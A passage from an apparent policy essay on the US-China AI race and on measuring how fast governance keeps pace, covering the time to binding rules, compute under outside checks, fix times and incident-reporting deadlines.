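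A lead in AI makes people safer only if the leader uses some of the extra time to work on safety. If American companies are racing one another as well as China, each may feel it has no time to spare, however far behind China is.

The main objection is that one side's lead feeds the security dilemma. China can't be sure that a coalition with much more powerful AI would use it only for defence, so it has reason to catch up, steal or sabotage. China News Service reported on 16 November that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, objected to closed and exclusive groups. She was not a neutral critic, since China was drafting its own export controls. But the chip restrictions give China more reason to make its own chips. If it succeeds, Washington will lose a possible penalty. It will also know less about how many chips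 China has, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

Supporters of a lead can answer that China would have built its own chips anyway, and that Bessent thinks it is probably many years behind. That is a good argument for the next few years, but it also means the United States has the most to offer in negotiations now, while China still wants something that only American companies and their suppliers can make. China may see a freeze agreed now as a way to keep it in second place, which is how the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

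Whichever strategy a government prefers, it needs to know roughly what its rival is building. Without that knowledge, it can't verify that the rival is keeping to a limit, time an act of sabotage or judge how much of its own lead it can safely give up. Counting chips and agreeing on how to report incidents would therefore be useful under any strategy.

### Putting numbers on the pace

Governments could show whether cooperation is falling behind by publishing a few measures every year, such as the time from the first danger to the first binding rule. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the EU's duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply 33 months later, in August 2025. California's law followed in January 2026. Both came much faster than the ban on chemical weapons, which took states decades. The United States and China, however, still had no binding rule on AI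 between them after four years. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI convention for signature in 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cover national defence.

The result depends on when the danger began. Anthropic first switched on its stronger safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that a new model needed them. Counted from then, the European rules took three months. Measuring in years can also mislead, because the technology changes so fast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, task length grew about 26-fold during the 33 months the EU took.

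Another measure is the share of frontier computing that is subject to any outside check. The share under international checks is zero because no international body inspects AI training. Nobody publishes a figure for national checks. Epoch AI's work suggests that outsiders could estimate total frontier computing, but governments would have to define what counts as a check. For example, Illinois will require an auditor to read a company's safety documents, but that auditor may never examine how the company uses its chips.

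The time from a disclosed danger to a completed fix is easier to measure, at least for software. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* covered flaws that attackers were known to be using in devices such as firewalls. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of them over the year, and took a median of 32 days. For the cryptographic weaknesses announced on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own repairs by mid-2027, at most seven months later. No comparable figure exists for hospitals or banks, or for dangerous behaviour in AI models, because developers have no standard way to report when they have corrected it.

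| Measure | Figures that exist | Figures that don't |
|---|---|---|
| First danger to first binding rule | 33 months in the EU, counted from ChatGPT; more than four years without one between the US and China | An agreed date for the first danger |
| Frontier computing under an outside check | Zero under international inspection | The share under national checks |
| Disclosed danger to completed fix | A median of 32 days for flaws in firewalls and similar devices; up to seven months planned for two companies' cryptography | Times for hospitals and banks, and for faults in AI models |
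| Incident to official report | Legal limits of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Actual reporting times; any limit between the US and China |

A government could improve any of these numbers without making people safer, for example by passing a weak rule quickly or defining a check so loosely that every data centre passes. The measures are more useful when considered together and over several years, particularly if someone outside government collects them. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they agree there on a deadline for reporting AI incidents to each other, it will provide one of the missing figures.
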